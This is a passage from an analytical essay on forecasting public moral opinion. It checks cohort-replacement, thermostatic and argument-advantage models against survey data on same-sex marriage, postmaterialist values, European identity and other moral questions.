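Support among Republicans could have risen and fallen between PRRI's two figures. Even so, PRRI's 2025 figure is eight points above Gallup's for the same year, and it is based on nearly 7,000 Republicans, compared with perhaps 300 for Gallup. Gallup interviews by telephone and asks whether same-sex marriages should have "the same rights as traditional marriages", while PRRI asks a plainer question online. Either difference might affect Republicans' answers more than other people's. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the conclusion that Republicans changed their minds is based on Gallup's polling alone.

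Party cues would have been hard to use in a forecast anyway, because the forecaster would first have had to predict what politicians would talk about. In 2020 Robert Jones, PRRI's founder, said Republican support had risen because same-sex marriage was absent from that year's campaign. By that reasoning, support could drop if the subject came back. Yet Jones also told CNN that the issue was "no longer a part of the American culture wars".

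### Public reaction against policy

Another explanation is that the public pushed back against liberal policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when the room is too cold and stops calling once it is warm enough. In the model, the public's demand for more of a policy (R) is the difference between the level it prefers (P*) and the level it has (P):

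R = P* − P

The change in demand from one year to the next is therefore ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP. If preferences don't change and government does more, demand for more falls. Wlezien tested this with American survey answers from 1973 to 1991 on whether the government spent too much or too little on defence and five social programmes. He found that demand for further increases fell when appropriations rose.

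The model does not easily apply to same-sex marriage. Wlezien's surveys measured R, whether people wanted more or less than they were getting. Gallup's question is closer to P*, since it is about whether the law should recognise these marriages at all. Someone who thinks it should can give the same answer before and after legalisation. The timing does not fit the model either, because the large change in policy came with the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2015, and support rose from 60% that May to 71% in 2022. *Effect of State and Local Sexual Orientation Anti-Discrimination Laws on Labor Market* (2024) finds that support for same-sex marriage also rose, and stayed higher, after states passed laws against job discrimination. Before then, support in those states had moved in parallel with support in the others.

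Atkinson and colleagues offer a looser version, which they call the implied thermostat. Most people do not follow policy, but they know which party holds the White House and infer the direction of policy from that. Opinion should then move in a conservative direction under Democratic presidents and in a liberal direction under Republican ones.

Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, tested whether opinion tends to move away from the president's party. They took the yearly change in the liberal share of opinion, reversed its sign in years with a Republican president, and averaged the results. A negative average means that it does. The average was negative on 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, including taxation, at −0.69 points a year. For gay rights it was +0.87, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

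The same test can be applied to Gallup's marriage question. For the May readings from 2006 to 2026, with each year assigned to whoever was president for most of it, the average is +1.05 points with a margin of about 1.7, so there is still no sign of a thermostatic effect. After 2022, support fell three points in the years assigned to Joe Biden, as a thermostatic effect would predict, but it fell another three in the first full year under Donald Trump, when it should have risen.

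One year under Trump is weak grounds for rejecting the idea, because Coggins and colleagues expect the public to respond gradually. *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022) reports Stuart Soroka and Wlezien's finding that the public as a whole adjusts to policy. Gallup's data up to 2025 do not look like that, since support fell only among Republicans. PRRI's data look a little more like it, since support also fell among independents, from 73% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

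### Issues that drift and issues that swing

Atkinson and colleagues found that opinion drifted in one direction for decades on issues of cultural shift, including gay rights, racial equality and women's equality. According to their theory, the long trend on these issues overwhelms short-term differences between the parties. Opinion on taxation and health care instead swings with the party in power, because each party takes the same side year after year and people's underlying preferences hardly change.

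A rising trend is worth extending only if opinion on the issue drifts, so a forecaster needs to know whether it does. Coggins and colleagues classed gay rights as a drifting issue using survey data that ended in 2010, when every long series on the subject was rising. They also argued that real changes of mind tend to be permanent, with no reason to reverse when a new party takes the White House. The fall since 2022 undid six points of a 44-point rise, which is too small to refute this, but it does show that the drift no longer outweighs all other influences on opinion.

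Same-sex marriage currently fits neither type well. Republicans and Democrats are 50 points apart in Gallup's 2026 poll, as expected for a party issue, yet national opinion has not swung against the president's party. Opinion on same-sex marriage may come to behave like opinion on abortion, which Coggins and colleagues found stayed between 60% and 70% liberal and moved away from the president's party within that range. If so, the best forecast for 2035 is support in the 60s, and the slope over any recent five-year period is nearly useless for predicting it.

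### Younger adults and the religious revival

Silver had expected cohort replacement to keep support rising even if nobody changed their mind. In 2015 that was reasonable. PRRI's figures by age show what has happened to it since:

| Age | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | 67% |
| 30–49 | 56% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 48% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 41% | 61% |

The gap in support between the youngest and oldest age groups shrank from 30 points in 2015 to six in 2025. If 1.5% of adults die each year and the same number of young adults replace them, this turnover would have added 0.45 points (0.015 × 30) to national support in 2015, but only 0.09 points in 2025. Most of the narrowing came from older people growing more favourable, so the rise in support itself removed most of the effect of turnover.

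Almost everyone aged 18 to 29 in 2025 was too young for PRRI's 2015 survey. This group is four points less supportive than 18-to-29-year-olds were in 2015, mainly because support among young independents fell from 75% to 64%. Support rose among young Democrats and held steady among young Republicans. The difference between the two groups can explain little of the national fall. If adults under 30 are a fifth of all adults, a four-point drop among them lowers total support by only 0.8 points over a decade. Population turnover could not have caused the fall in three years either. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, 4.5% were replaced between 2022 and 2025, and support would have fallen by four points only if nearly all of those who died were supporters and nearly all the newcomers were opponents. So people already in the adult population must have changed their answers.

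Gallup's 2026 poll found a different age pattern, with support at 78% among people aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those 55 and over. Those figures imply that generational replacement is still raising support by about 0.4 points a year. Since overall support fell, people changing their minds must have lowered it by more than that.

Silver had also suggested that reversing the trend might take a religious revival among the young, but the fall did not depend on one. In PRRI's surveys, support also fell among religiously unaffiliated Americans, which greater piety cannot explain, while white evangelical Protestants were slightly more supportive in 2025 than in the 2020 survey (34%). Support in the two groups differed by 45 points in 2025, so lowering national support by four points through conversion alone would have required about 9% of all adults, or a third of the unaffiliated, to move from the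 first group to the second.

### A pause or a turn

Reports of the same Gallup poll describe the change differently. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that acceptance of same-sex marriage and relationships had flattened, while Gallup wrote that attitudes had plateaued and begun to slide back.

Support in Gallup's polls has fallen before and then recovered. It dropped six points between 2007 and 2008 but had reached 53% by 2011. The recent fall also looks smaller over a longer period. A straight line through the ten May polls from 2017 to 2026 rises by 0.36 points a year, plus or minus 0.44, which is hard to distinguish from no trend. On this reading, the rapid rise ended around 2017 and support then leveled off in the upper 60s, with a high of 71%.

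The recent fall may be a real reversal, because support has dropped in three successive Gallup polls, whereas the 2007 figure was a single high reading. Moral acceptance and support for laws against discrimination have also declined, and in 2026 the decline spread to independents. Some people who had accepted same-sex marriage seem to have changed their minds, which neither cohort replacement nor a ceiling on support would cause.

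PRRI's surveys should separate the two readings before Gallup's do. If support keeps falling at the pace of 2022 to 2025, PRRI will find about 62% in 2027, a further drop of more than twice the margin of error for a difference between surveys. Gallup would find 62% in 2028, too close to 65% to distinguish given its margin of error. If support rises in both series while Trump is still president and then falls under a Democrat, that would mean opinion on same-sex marriage now moves against the president's party. Longer-range forecasts depend most on the next group of under-30s. Americans under 30 are still six points more supportive than the oldest Americans in PRRI's data, but if new adults are less supportive than the people they replace, generational turnover will start to lower support instead of raising it.

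## Forecasts from generational replacement: postmaterialist values and European identity

Silver expected generational turnover to keep support for same-sex marriage rising even if nobody changed their mind. Political scientists and demographers studying Europe have based entire forecasts on such turnover, assuming that people form their basic views by early adulthood and mostly keep them.

### Ageing opinion like a population

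A forecaster can project opinion much as a demographer projects a population. The forecaster estimates each birth cohort's level of support from surveys and assumes that it stays fixed, then ages the cohorts, removes the people expected to die, adds the young people who come of age and recomputes the average. Striessnig and Lutz (2016), in *Demographic Strengthening of European Identity*, take the idea from the demographer Norman Ryder, who called this turnover demographic metabolism. Ryder thought that a society of immortals would resemble "a stagnant pond" because people change little once their attitudes have formed.

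Suppose a country has three adult cohorts of equal size, nobody ever changes their mind, and everyone dies at 80:

| Born | Support in 2000 | Support in 2020 | Support in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1940 | 30% | – | – |
| 1941–1960 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1961–1980 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1981–2000 | – | 70% | 70% |
| 2001–2020 | – | – | 70% |
| All adults | 50% | 63.3% | 70% |

Support rises by 20 points although no individual has moved. It stops at 70% because the surviving cohorts no longer differ.

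The 70% for the two youngest cohorts is a guess, since neither had reached adulthood in 2000. It applies to a third of all adults after twenty years and two-thirds after forty. Earlier cohorts were each 20 points more favourable than the one before. If the 1981–2000 cohort continues that pattern, it starts at 90% and the average in 2020 is already 70%, but the next cohort would then have to start at 110%, which is impossible. If the 1981–2000 cohort instead resembles people born in 1941–1960, the average in 2020 is only 56.7%.

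### Splitting past change in two

Past surveys can show how far people have in fact kept their views. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a simple method, which is to pool the respondents from every round of a survey and fit the equation

opinion = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Here b is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and c is the difference between respondents to the same survey who were born a year apart. Within-cohort change is b times the years elapsed. Cohort replacement is c times the change in the respondents' average birth year. If straight lines describe the data well, the two add up to the total change.

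Figures from the previous sections give a rough estimate for same-sex marriage. Support in the General Social Survey rose by 47.6 points between 1988 and 2016. In PRRI's 2015 survey, adults under 30 were 30 points more supportive than those over 65. The two groups' average ages are about 50 years apart, so c is about 0.6 points per birth year. If the average birth year of American adults rose by 25 years over the period (slightly less than the 28 years that passed, because the population aged), replacement contributed 0.6 × 25, or 15 points. That leaves about 33 points for within-cohort change, so b is about 1.2 points a year and replacement accounts for roughly a third of the rise.

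Dawn Baunach did the decomposition on the survey responses themselves. Baunach told the Kansas City radio station KCUR (2013) that 72% of Americans disapproved of same-sex marriage in 1988 and 13% approved. By 2010, disapproval had fallen by almost half and approval had quadrupled. Baunach's published results attribute most of this change to people changing their minds. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which uses answers from 13,483 adults in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018, also finds that support depended more on when people were surveyed than on their generation.

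Other polling firms' data show a similar pattern, even where the pollster stressed generations. Pew Research Center (2013) reported that support for same-sex marriage had grown from 33% in 2003 to 49% in 2013, and attributed much of the shift to the arrival of Millennials, those born since 1980. Millennials had gone from 9% to 27% of adults, and their support from 51% to 70%. Support among everyone else must therefore have risen from about 31% to 41%. Millennials' growing share of adults explains only about 4.4 of the 16 points, and rising support within the two groups explains the other 11.6. Because this two-group comparison misses the deaths of the oldest and least supportive people, the true contribution of replacement was somewhat larger.

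When Pew asked people directly, 14% of all adults said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage, while at most 3% were opponents who had not always been opposed. The 11-point difference is close to the calculated 11.6, though partly by luck, because the question gave no starting date and people misremember what they used to think. About a third of the converts said they knew someone gay, and nearly a fifth said the world had changed and this kind of shift was inevitable.

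An older forecast about tolerance also underestimated how much people would change their minds. After a survey in 1954, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer predicted that Americans would become more tolerant of communists and atheists as better-educated generations came of age. In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis compared Stouffer's survey with General Social Survey answers from 1972 and 1973. Tolerant answers had risen by about 23 points. About four of those points came from the higher education of later cohorts, as Stouffer had predicted, and five came from cohort replacement apart from education, so more than half of the rise had other causes.

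The shares of a trend due to cohort replacement and to people changing their minds can also shift when the trend reverses, as attitudes to gay sex did around 1990. Keleher and Smith found that both had substantial effects after 1991. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes* (Kranjac and Wagmiller 2021) therefore splits the years from 1973 to 2018 into three periods and decomposes the change in each separately.

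### Age, period and cohort

The coefficient c is harder to interpret than it looks, because in any one survey the people born later are also younger. If they are more liberal, they may belong to a more liberal generation and stay that way. Or people may simply grow more conservative with age, which is an age effect. Events can also move everyone at once, which is a period effect. An equation with all of them would be

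opinion = α × age + π × year + γ × birth year

The survey year always equals birth year plus age, so adding any number to both α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves the equation's prediction unchanged for every person in every survey. More interviews therefore do not help to separate the three coefficients.

For example, suppose that each cohort's support stays flat over time and that each birth year is half a point more favourable than the one before. Generational differences alone could produce this pattern (γ = 0.5). The same pattern would also appear if support fell by half a point for each year people aged (α = −0.5), rose by half a point a year across the whole society (π = 0.5), and did not depend on generation (γ = 0).

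If every effect continues, both explanations lead to the same forecast. But forecasters rarely try to predict future events, so they usually set the period effect to zero. Under the generational explanation, average support then rises by 10 points in twenty years. Under the other explanation, it does not rise if the age structure stays the same, and it falls if the population ages.

Firebaugh's decomposition avoids the problem by leaving the effects mixed, so b equals α + π and c equals γ − α. This is a sound way to account for past change. But a forecaster who treats c as a lasting difference between generations needs a reason from outside the equation to believe that age matters little.

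### Postmaterialist values in western Europe

The best-known forecast of this kind came from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued in 1971 that the prosperity after the Second World War was changing basic values and, with them, what people wanted most from their country. He thought people who had grown up poor or in danger would keep putting economic and physical security first, while those who had grown up secure would care more about freedom and having a say. He called these outlooks materialist and postmaterialist, and expected a slow shift towards postmaterialism as older Europeans died.

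Survey respondents pick two of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Those who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick more say and free speech count as postmaterialists, and those who pick any other pair count as mixed. The index is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists.

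In 1970, surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands found more than 12 materialists for every postmaterialist among people aged 65 and over, while postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists among the under-25s. Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, calculated that if cohorts kept their values, the two groups would be equal in number within four decades, or by about 2010. The direction of change was a real forecast, published in 1971, but the date comes from the 2008 article, written when the outcome was almost known.

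The forecast did well by that article's figures. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists four to one in the early 1970s, but postmaterialists were slightly ahead by 2006.

The last step is doubtful, however, because some of the final rise probably came from a change of surveys. The data up to 1997 come mostly from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, while the readings for 1999 and 2006 come from the Values Surveys. *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (Tormos 2012) followed the Eurobarometer series alone. In that series, the index rose from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999, when the Netherlands was the only one of the six countries with more postmaterialists than materialists. At that pace, the index would have reached zero in about 2022. Reaching zero by 2006 would have required a 12-point rise in seven years, after a 15-point rise in the previous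 29, even though Inglehart himself describes the shift as tapering off.

Tormos's figures for separate cohorts also show how little a fixed level describes them in the short run:

| Born | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916–1925 | −31 | −41 | −26 | −38 |
| 1926–1935 | −28 | −41 | −22 | −31 |
| 1936–1945 | −19 | −38 | −8 | −13 |
| 1946–1954 | +4 | −28 | −2 | −12 |

Postmaterialism fell in every cohort in the 1970s and recovered in the 1980s. Inflation is the likely reason, especially as one of the four goals is fighting rising prices. In *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, Abramson and Inglehart (1992) found that materialism rose and fell with inflation in all eight countries, though only weakly in Belgium.

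These swings threw off a projection that Abramson and Inglehart had published in 1987. By 1990 postmaterialism had already grown more than projected, because all six cohorts they could follow from 1985 had moved towards it. They replied that they could estimate future replacement but not future period effects. That is true, but their projection therefore left out the larger influence on postmaterialism over the next five years.

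The swings matter less over thirty years, but how much less is disputed. Tormos used one of Abramson and Inglehart's own methods, which calculates how the population's values would have changed if the adults of 1970 had never died and nobody new had joined them. Any change in this imaginary population must come from people changing their minds. After fitting straight lines to the real and imaginary series, Tormos attributed between 63% and 76% of the growth to changes of mind. The higher figures come from versions that drop the oldest cohorts once they become small. Those cohorts were the most materialist, so dropping them counts some replacement as change of mind.

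The straight lines are a bigger problem, because the line for the real population rises by 26.8 points, while the index itself rose by 15.3. Applying Tormos's own cohort figures for 1970 and 1999 to the imaginary population raises its index only from −27.6 to about −24. By this calculation, people changing their minds produced about a quarter of the rise, and replacement produced the rest. Inglehart's view that the ups and downs cancel out in the long run therefore fits the change between those two years fairly well. It would fit much less well for a period starting in 1980, when inflation had lowered every cohort's score.

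Some critics, including the political scientist Phillips Shively, doubted that Inglehart had ruled out an age effect. Repeated surveys count against a strong one, since the cohorts in the table did not become steadily more materialist as they aged, though a period effect could have hidden such a change. Inglehart's best reply is that the young and the old had similar values in poor countries that had seen little growth for fifty years. If ageing itself made people more traditional, the old should have been more traditional than the young there too.

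Inglehart also reported answers to a more plainly moral question, on which many adults must have changed their minds. In 1981, 44% of people in five of the countries said that homosexuality is never justifiable, including 75% of those aged 65 and over and 34% of those aged 18 to 24. By 2006 the figure was 21%. If the adults of 1981 had kept their views, at least a third of the survivors would still have given that answer. People who had become adults since 1981, perhaps two-fifths of all adults by 2006, would have had to reject it almost unanimously to bring the average down to 21%.

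By 2006 generational replacement was also doing less to raise the postmaterialist index. The two youngest cohorts were no more postmaterialist than the people born just after the war, and the gap between the oldest and youngest had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size. Inglehart expected replacement to stop raising the index within about two decades unless security began to improve again. This fits the theory, since according to *After Postmaterialism*, generational differences disappear once young people no longer grow up more secure than their elders. To predict the slowdown, a forecaster in 1970 would have needed to foresee the unemployment and welfare cuts that Inglehart blames for it.

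### European identity to 2030

Wolfgang Lutz, Sylvia Kritzinger and Vegard Skirbekk published a more explicit forecast in *Science* in 2006. IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Lutz led the population programme, reprinted it with some of the supporting tables in its *Population Network Newsletter* (2006). They forecast answers to a Eurobarometer question that asks people whether, in the near future, they see themselves as only their own nationality, as some combination of that and European, or as only European. The question measures identity rather than a moral view, but the method would be the same for moral views. In *Demographic Metabolism*, Lutz later presented the forecast as an example of a theory that could give the social sciences predictive power for decades ahead.

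In 2004, 58% of adults in the 15 countries that had been in the EU since 1995 or earlier felt at least partly European. Lutz, Kritzinger and Skirbekk fitted a model to 185,568 interviews from 12 surveys, with terms for the survey year, the year of birth and five-year age groups. The share who felt at least partly European rose by 0.48 percentage points with each later birth year, while the effect of the survey year was too small to distinguish from zero. If these patterns continued, 226 million adults (68%) would feel at least partly European in 2030, and 104 million would identify only with their own country.

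The model could separate age, period and cohort effects only by assuming that everyone in a five-year age group was the same age, which breaks the exact link between age, year and birth year. The researchers also compared the age curves for 1996 and 2004 and found that the humps had moved to older ages as the cohorts aged, which is better evidence that generations differed.

Striessnig and Lutz checked the forecast against Eurobarometer's 2013 survey, which followed the financial crisis and several years of trouble in the eurozone. The model had projected that 58.6% of people over 35 would identify as European, and the survey found 57.9%. Among those aged 15 to 24, however, the share was 8 to 9 percentage points below the forecast. Older people had kept their identities, but new cohorts were no longer more European than earlier ones, much as the youngest Americans recently stopped being more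 favourable to same-sex marriage than their predecessors.

For the whole population, misses of that size make the forecast roughly two points too high. The share in 2013 was 61%, so a forecast of no change from 58% would have been three points too low. The method was therefore only slightly more accurate than the simplest baseline. Striessnig and Lutz conclude that following cohorts is much more reliable than extending a population-wide trend, but they did not test such a trend line on the same data.

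The accuracy among over-35s also depends on averaging across countries. These are the shares feeling at least partly European:

| Country | Average, 1996–2004 | 2013 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| Austria | 51% | 64% | +13 |
| Sweden | 45% | 57% | +12 |
| United Kingdom | 40% | 38% | −2 |
| France | 68% | 62% | −6 |
| Ireland | 53% | 46% | −7 |

At half a point per birth year, thirteen years of generational replacement should raise the share by about six points. The share rose by more than twice that in Germany and fell by six points in France, so many people in both countries must have changed their answers. These changes happened to offset each other in the total. A cohort forecast for France alone would have predicted a rise instead of a fall.

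The check covers only the first nine years after 2004. If everyone born since 1989 stays 8 or 9 points below the forecast, and this group makes up about a third of adults in 2030, the share that year will be around 65% instead of 68%. Besides crises, pessimistic commentary may affect this group. Striessnig suggested, in remarks published by the news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, that when commentators keep calling the EU doomed, young people may come to believe it and so help make it come true.

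More recent surveys look favourable but do not show whether the forecast was right. Eurobarometer's *Public opinion in the European Union* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 75% of respondents felt that they were citizens of the EU, 29% definitely and 46% to some extent. That equalled the record from a year earlier (The Brussels Times' *Survey shows record support for EU membership as security threats grow*). This figure is not comparable with the projected 68%, because someone can feel like an EU citizen and still call themselves only Italian. The set of countries has also changed, since the EU has gained eastern members and lost the United Kingdom, which had the lowest share in the original forecast. EUDENTIFY, a research project that built a new measure of European identity, criticises the field for relying on the single question about national and European identity.

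### Evidence from people interviewed more than once

A cohort's average can stay the same while its members change their minds in opposite directions. Researchers can detect this with panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, but not with surveys that draw a new sample each time.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used such panels to test how settled people's views are. Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey interviewed several groups of Americans three times each, two years apart, and Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 of the questions. If people change their minds for good, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If their views are settled and their answers just vary a little, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Overall, the answers fit the settled pattern better. Lasting change was somewhat more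 common among younger people and on prominent public issues, and same-sex marriage was among the most prominent in those years.

That helps to explain why cohort projection worked tolerably for European identity among the over-35s but would have badly underestimated acceptance of same-sex marriage. The method suits questions on which generations differ, adults have settled views and there is little campaigning, but people mostly want forecasts for contested questions.

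A forecaster can use panels and Firebaugh's b to detect that adults are changing their minds, but has much less warning about new cohorts. Eurobarometer interviews people aged 15 and over, so a forecaster can learn what the next adults think only about three years ahead. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that people this young are also the most likely to change their minds again.

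## Forecasts from the arguments behind moral positions

Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson tried to forecast moral opinion from a cause of change, not just from past trends. In their theory, some positions are easier to defend than their opposites with arguments that nearly everyone accepts, and those positions gain support as long as people keep arguing.

### How arguments could move opinion

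The theory builds on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm, fairness and liberty, and psychologists call arguments about these concerns "individualizing". They call arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, which matter mainly to conservatives, "binding".

People hear moral arguments in the media and in conversation, and the kinds of argument differ by position. Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty (individualizing arguments), and opponents to purity and authority (binding arguments). An argument occasionally changes someone's mind, but only if it is of a kind that person cares about. Individualizing arguments can therefore sway almost anyone, but binding arguments sway few liberals. The position that individualizing arguments support more strongly has the argument advantage,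 and liberals gradually move towards it. Conservatives are open to both kinds, so they move towards whichever position they hear defended more often. As liberals shift, that is increasingly the position with the argument advantage.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) set this out as a formal model in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. In each period, a person hears an argument for someone else's position with probability d. If the two people disagree, the argument persuades a conservative listener with probability s, whichever side it supports. It persuades a liberal listener with probability s if it supports the advantaged position and (1 − a)s if it opposes that position, where a, between 0 and 1, is the size of the advantage.

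Let q be the share of liberals in the population, l the support for the advantaged position among liberals, and p its support among everyone. Supporters hear opponents' arguments as often as opponents hear supporters', so most conversions cancel out. The remainder comes from liberals who already hold the advantaged position and resist an argument against it. Weighting the model's equations for the two groups by their size gives

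change in p = d × s × a × q × l × (1 − p)

Suppose half the population is liberal and half is conservative, both groups are evenly split on the issue, a is 0.4, and d × s is 0.1 a year. Support then rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, in the first year. All of that rise comes from liberals, whose support grows by one point. Support among conservatives starts to rise a year later.

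*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the assumption about which arguments persuade liberals and which persuade conservatives. In the study, 375 Americans rated their agreement with nine moral positions from −100 to 100, then again about a week later. Some participants read a short argument for each position before the second rating. Compared with reading nothing, individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives about nine points towards the positions. Binding arguments moved conservatives by eight points and had no detectable effect on liberals. These results fit the theory, but participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading, so the study does not show whether the changes last, as they would need to for a forecast decades ahead.

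### Measuring the argument advantage

*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) measured the advantage using ratings from 568 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. Each of 98 questions from the General Social Survey had about 110 raters. Raters answered the question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and ticked the arguments on a list that justified their answer. They then ticked the arguments they expected someone with the opposite answer to choose.

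For each individualizing argument, the researchers take the share of raters who ticked it for a position and subtract the share who ticked it for the opposite position. If 50% tick a fairness argument for a position and 20% tick it for the opposite position, the difference is 0.3. The argument advantage is the average of these differences and runs from −1 to 1.

Liberals and conservatives gave almost the same scores, as did men and women, and younger and older people. Agreement between such groups was close to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, which is what the researchers would expect if only sampling error separated the groups. Raters can evidently recognise the other side's arguments, so the score does not simply measure how many of them hold the position.

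### From ratings to a yearly rate

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned these scores into forecasts. They assumed a logit trend for every opinion and estimated its past slope. Across 97 opinions, they then fitted a straight line relating the slopes to the argument advantages:

step in log-odds = α + β × argument advantage

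The estimates were α = 0.00 and β = 0.24. Each step appears to cover a two-year survey round, because a yearly step of that size would have made acceptance of gay sex rise about twice as fast as it did. If so, the yearly rate is 0.12 times the argument advantage. Near 50% support, the yearly rise in percentage points is about three times the advantage, or 1.5 points for an advantage of 0.5 and 0.6 points for an advantage of 0.2.

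Since α is zero, the direction of the forecast depends only on the sign of the advantage. A forecaster needs only a rating of the question's arguments and a β estimated from other questions, so the method works even without past survey data on the question itself.

### The fit to past change

The four researchers' 2019 study compared the arguments for each position on 74 issues with 44 years of GSS answers. They also published forecasts for these issues in the Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development*. Jansson and Strimling report that support from individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion had changed, while binding arguments explained little. In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage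 and trend on 35 policies. For example, support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries, a policy that individualizing arguments count against, fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

A correlation with past change is not yet a forecast. In 2022, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson therefore worked out what their method would have predicted for 2018 from earlier starting dates, on 63 opinions. They compared it with extending each opinion's own trend and with assuming no change. These are the typical errors in percentage points (the square roots of the mean squared errors they published):

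| Starting year | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2012 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The comparison favors argument advantage because the raters scored the arguments years after 2010. The "2010" forecast based on those scores therefore used information that nobody had in 2010, whereas the trend forecast used only earlier surveys.

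### The first real test

The 2022 article also included forecasts for 102 opinions up to 2030, with prediction intervals. The researchers made the forecasts before the next GSS data came out and registered in advance how they would score them, mainly by whether they beat a forecast of no change.

The pandemic led NORC to postpone the 2020 survey to 2021 and replace interviewers with web questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Strimling and colleagues extended their forecasts by a year to match and scored them on the 60 opinions the survey covered.

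The forecasts' typical error was 5.4 points, a small but statistically significant improvement on the 5.7 points from assuming no change. Extending past trends also gave an error of 5.4 points. Argument advantage correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for past trends. In the Institute for Futures Studies' press release *The triumph of secular individualism*, Strimling said the model had done "considerably better than all known methods", but its tie with past trends on typical error does not support that claim.

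The researchers also repeated the analysis without 14 questions about race, police violence and free speech for racists or advocates of military rule, because they suspected that the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had shifted those answers. On the other 46 questions, the typical error was 4.0 points for argument advantage, 4.3 for past trends and 4.6 for no change, and argument advantage got the direction of change right 76% of the time. On the 14 excluded questions, the published averages imply errors of about 8.7 points for argument advantage, 8.2 for past trends and 8.4 for no change, so argument advantage was the least accurate. The exclusion was not in the registered plan, and a forecaster cannot know beforehand which questions events will affect.

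The errors also differed a good deal by issue:

| Issue, 2018 to 2021 | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality (several questions) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Abortion (several questions) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Legalising marijuana | 5.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Death penalty | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Gun law | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Spanking | 9.7 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The error of the no-change forecast equals the size of the actual change. Approval of spanking fell by 11.6 points in three years, but the argument forecast predicted a fall of only about two points. On the death penalty, it predicted one point of a seven-point change.

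Some of these changes may come from the switch to the web. If online respondents were more liberal than the people interviewers used to reach, the switch would have made the argument forecasts look more accurate, because individualizing arguments favour the liberal side of most issues.

### Later surveys and two named forecasts

Two more GSS rounds have followed. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the share who said gay sex was "not wrong at all" or "wrong only sometimes" was 63% in 2018, 69% in 2021 and 68% in 2022, according to the answer counts on the General Social Survey's *homosex* page. These counts are unweighted, but weighting probably matters little here, since the counts put "not wrong at all" at 62% in 2021 and Demo Memo (2022) reports 61%.

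In the 2025 global study, acceptance of gay sex has an argument advantage of 0.53, measured on a slightly different rating scale. With that value, the model forecasts acceptance of roughly 67% for 2021, 69% for 2022 and 71% for 2024. The 2021 and 2022 forecasts are within about two percentage points of the survey results. In *Sexual morality*, the data scientist Allen Downey finds that opposition has risen a little since 2020, so acceptance in 2024 was probably below 70% and the forecast too high. The forecast would still be more accurate than assuming no change since 2018 if acceptance in 2024 was above 67%. On its download page, the General Social Survey asks users to consider how experiments and the method of data collection may have affected the 2024 estimates.

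The recent reversal is clearer in Gallup's polls. Gallup (2025) found that 67% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2018 and 64% did in 2025. With the same yearly increase, the model would have forecast 76% for 2025. That is 12 points too high, while assuming no change since 2018 would have given a forecast three points too high.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of change in opinion on sex before marriage. Raters gave acceptance an advantage of 0.35, and Downey finds that the share of Americans who call premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. But Downey attributes more of this fall to differences between birth cohorts than to people changing their minds, which is what the theory is mainly about. According to Eriksson and colleagues, however, arguments can also produce differences between generations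 if young people take their first opinions from their elders and then change them more often.

The 2022 press release included a forecast that support for abortion rights would grow slowly until it became the dominant view. The share of Americans who think abortion should be legal whenever the woman wants it had risen from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. The global study's estimate of the argument advantage, 0.20, implies a gain of about 0.6 percentage points a year. Answers to the GSS abortion questions shifted by about six points between 2018 and 2021, more than three times that pace, so the 2021 survey is a poor test of slow growth.

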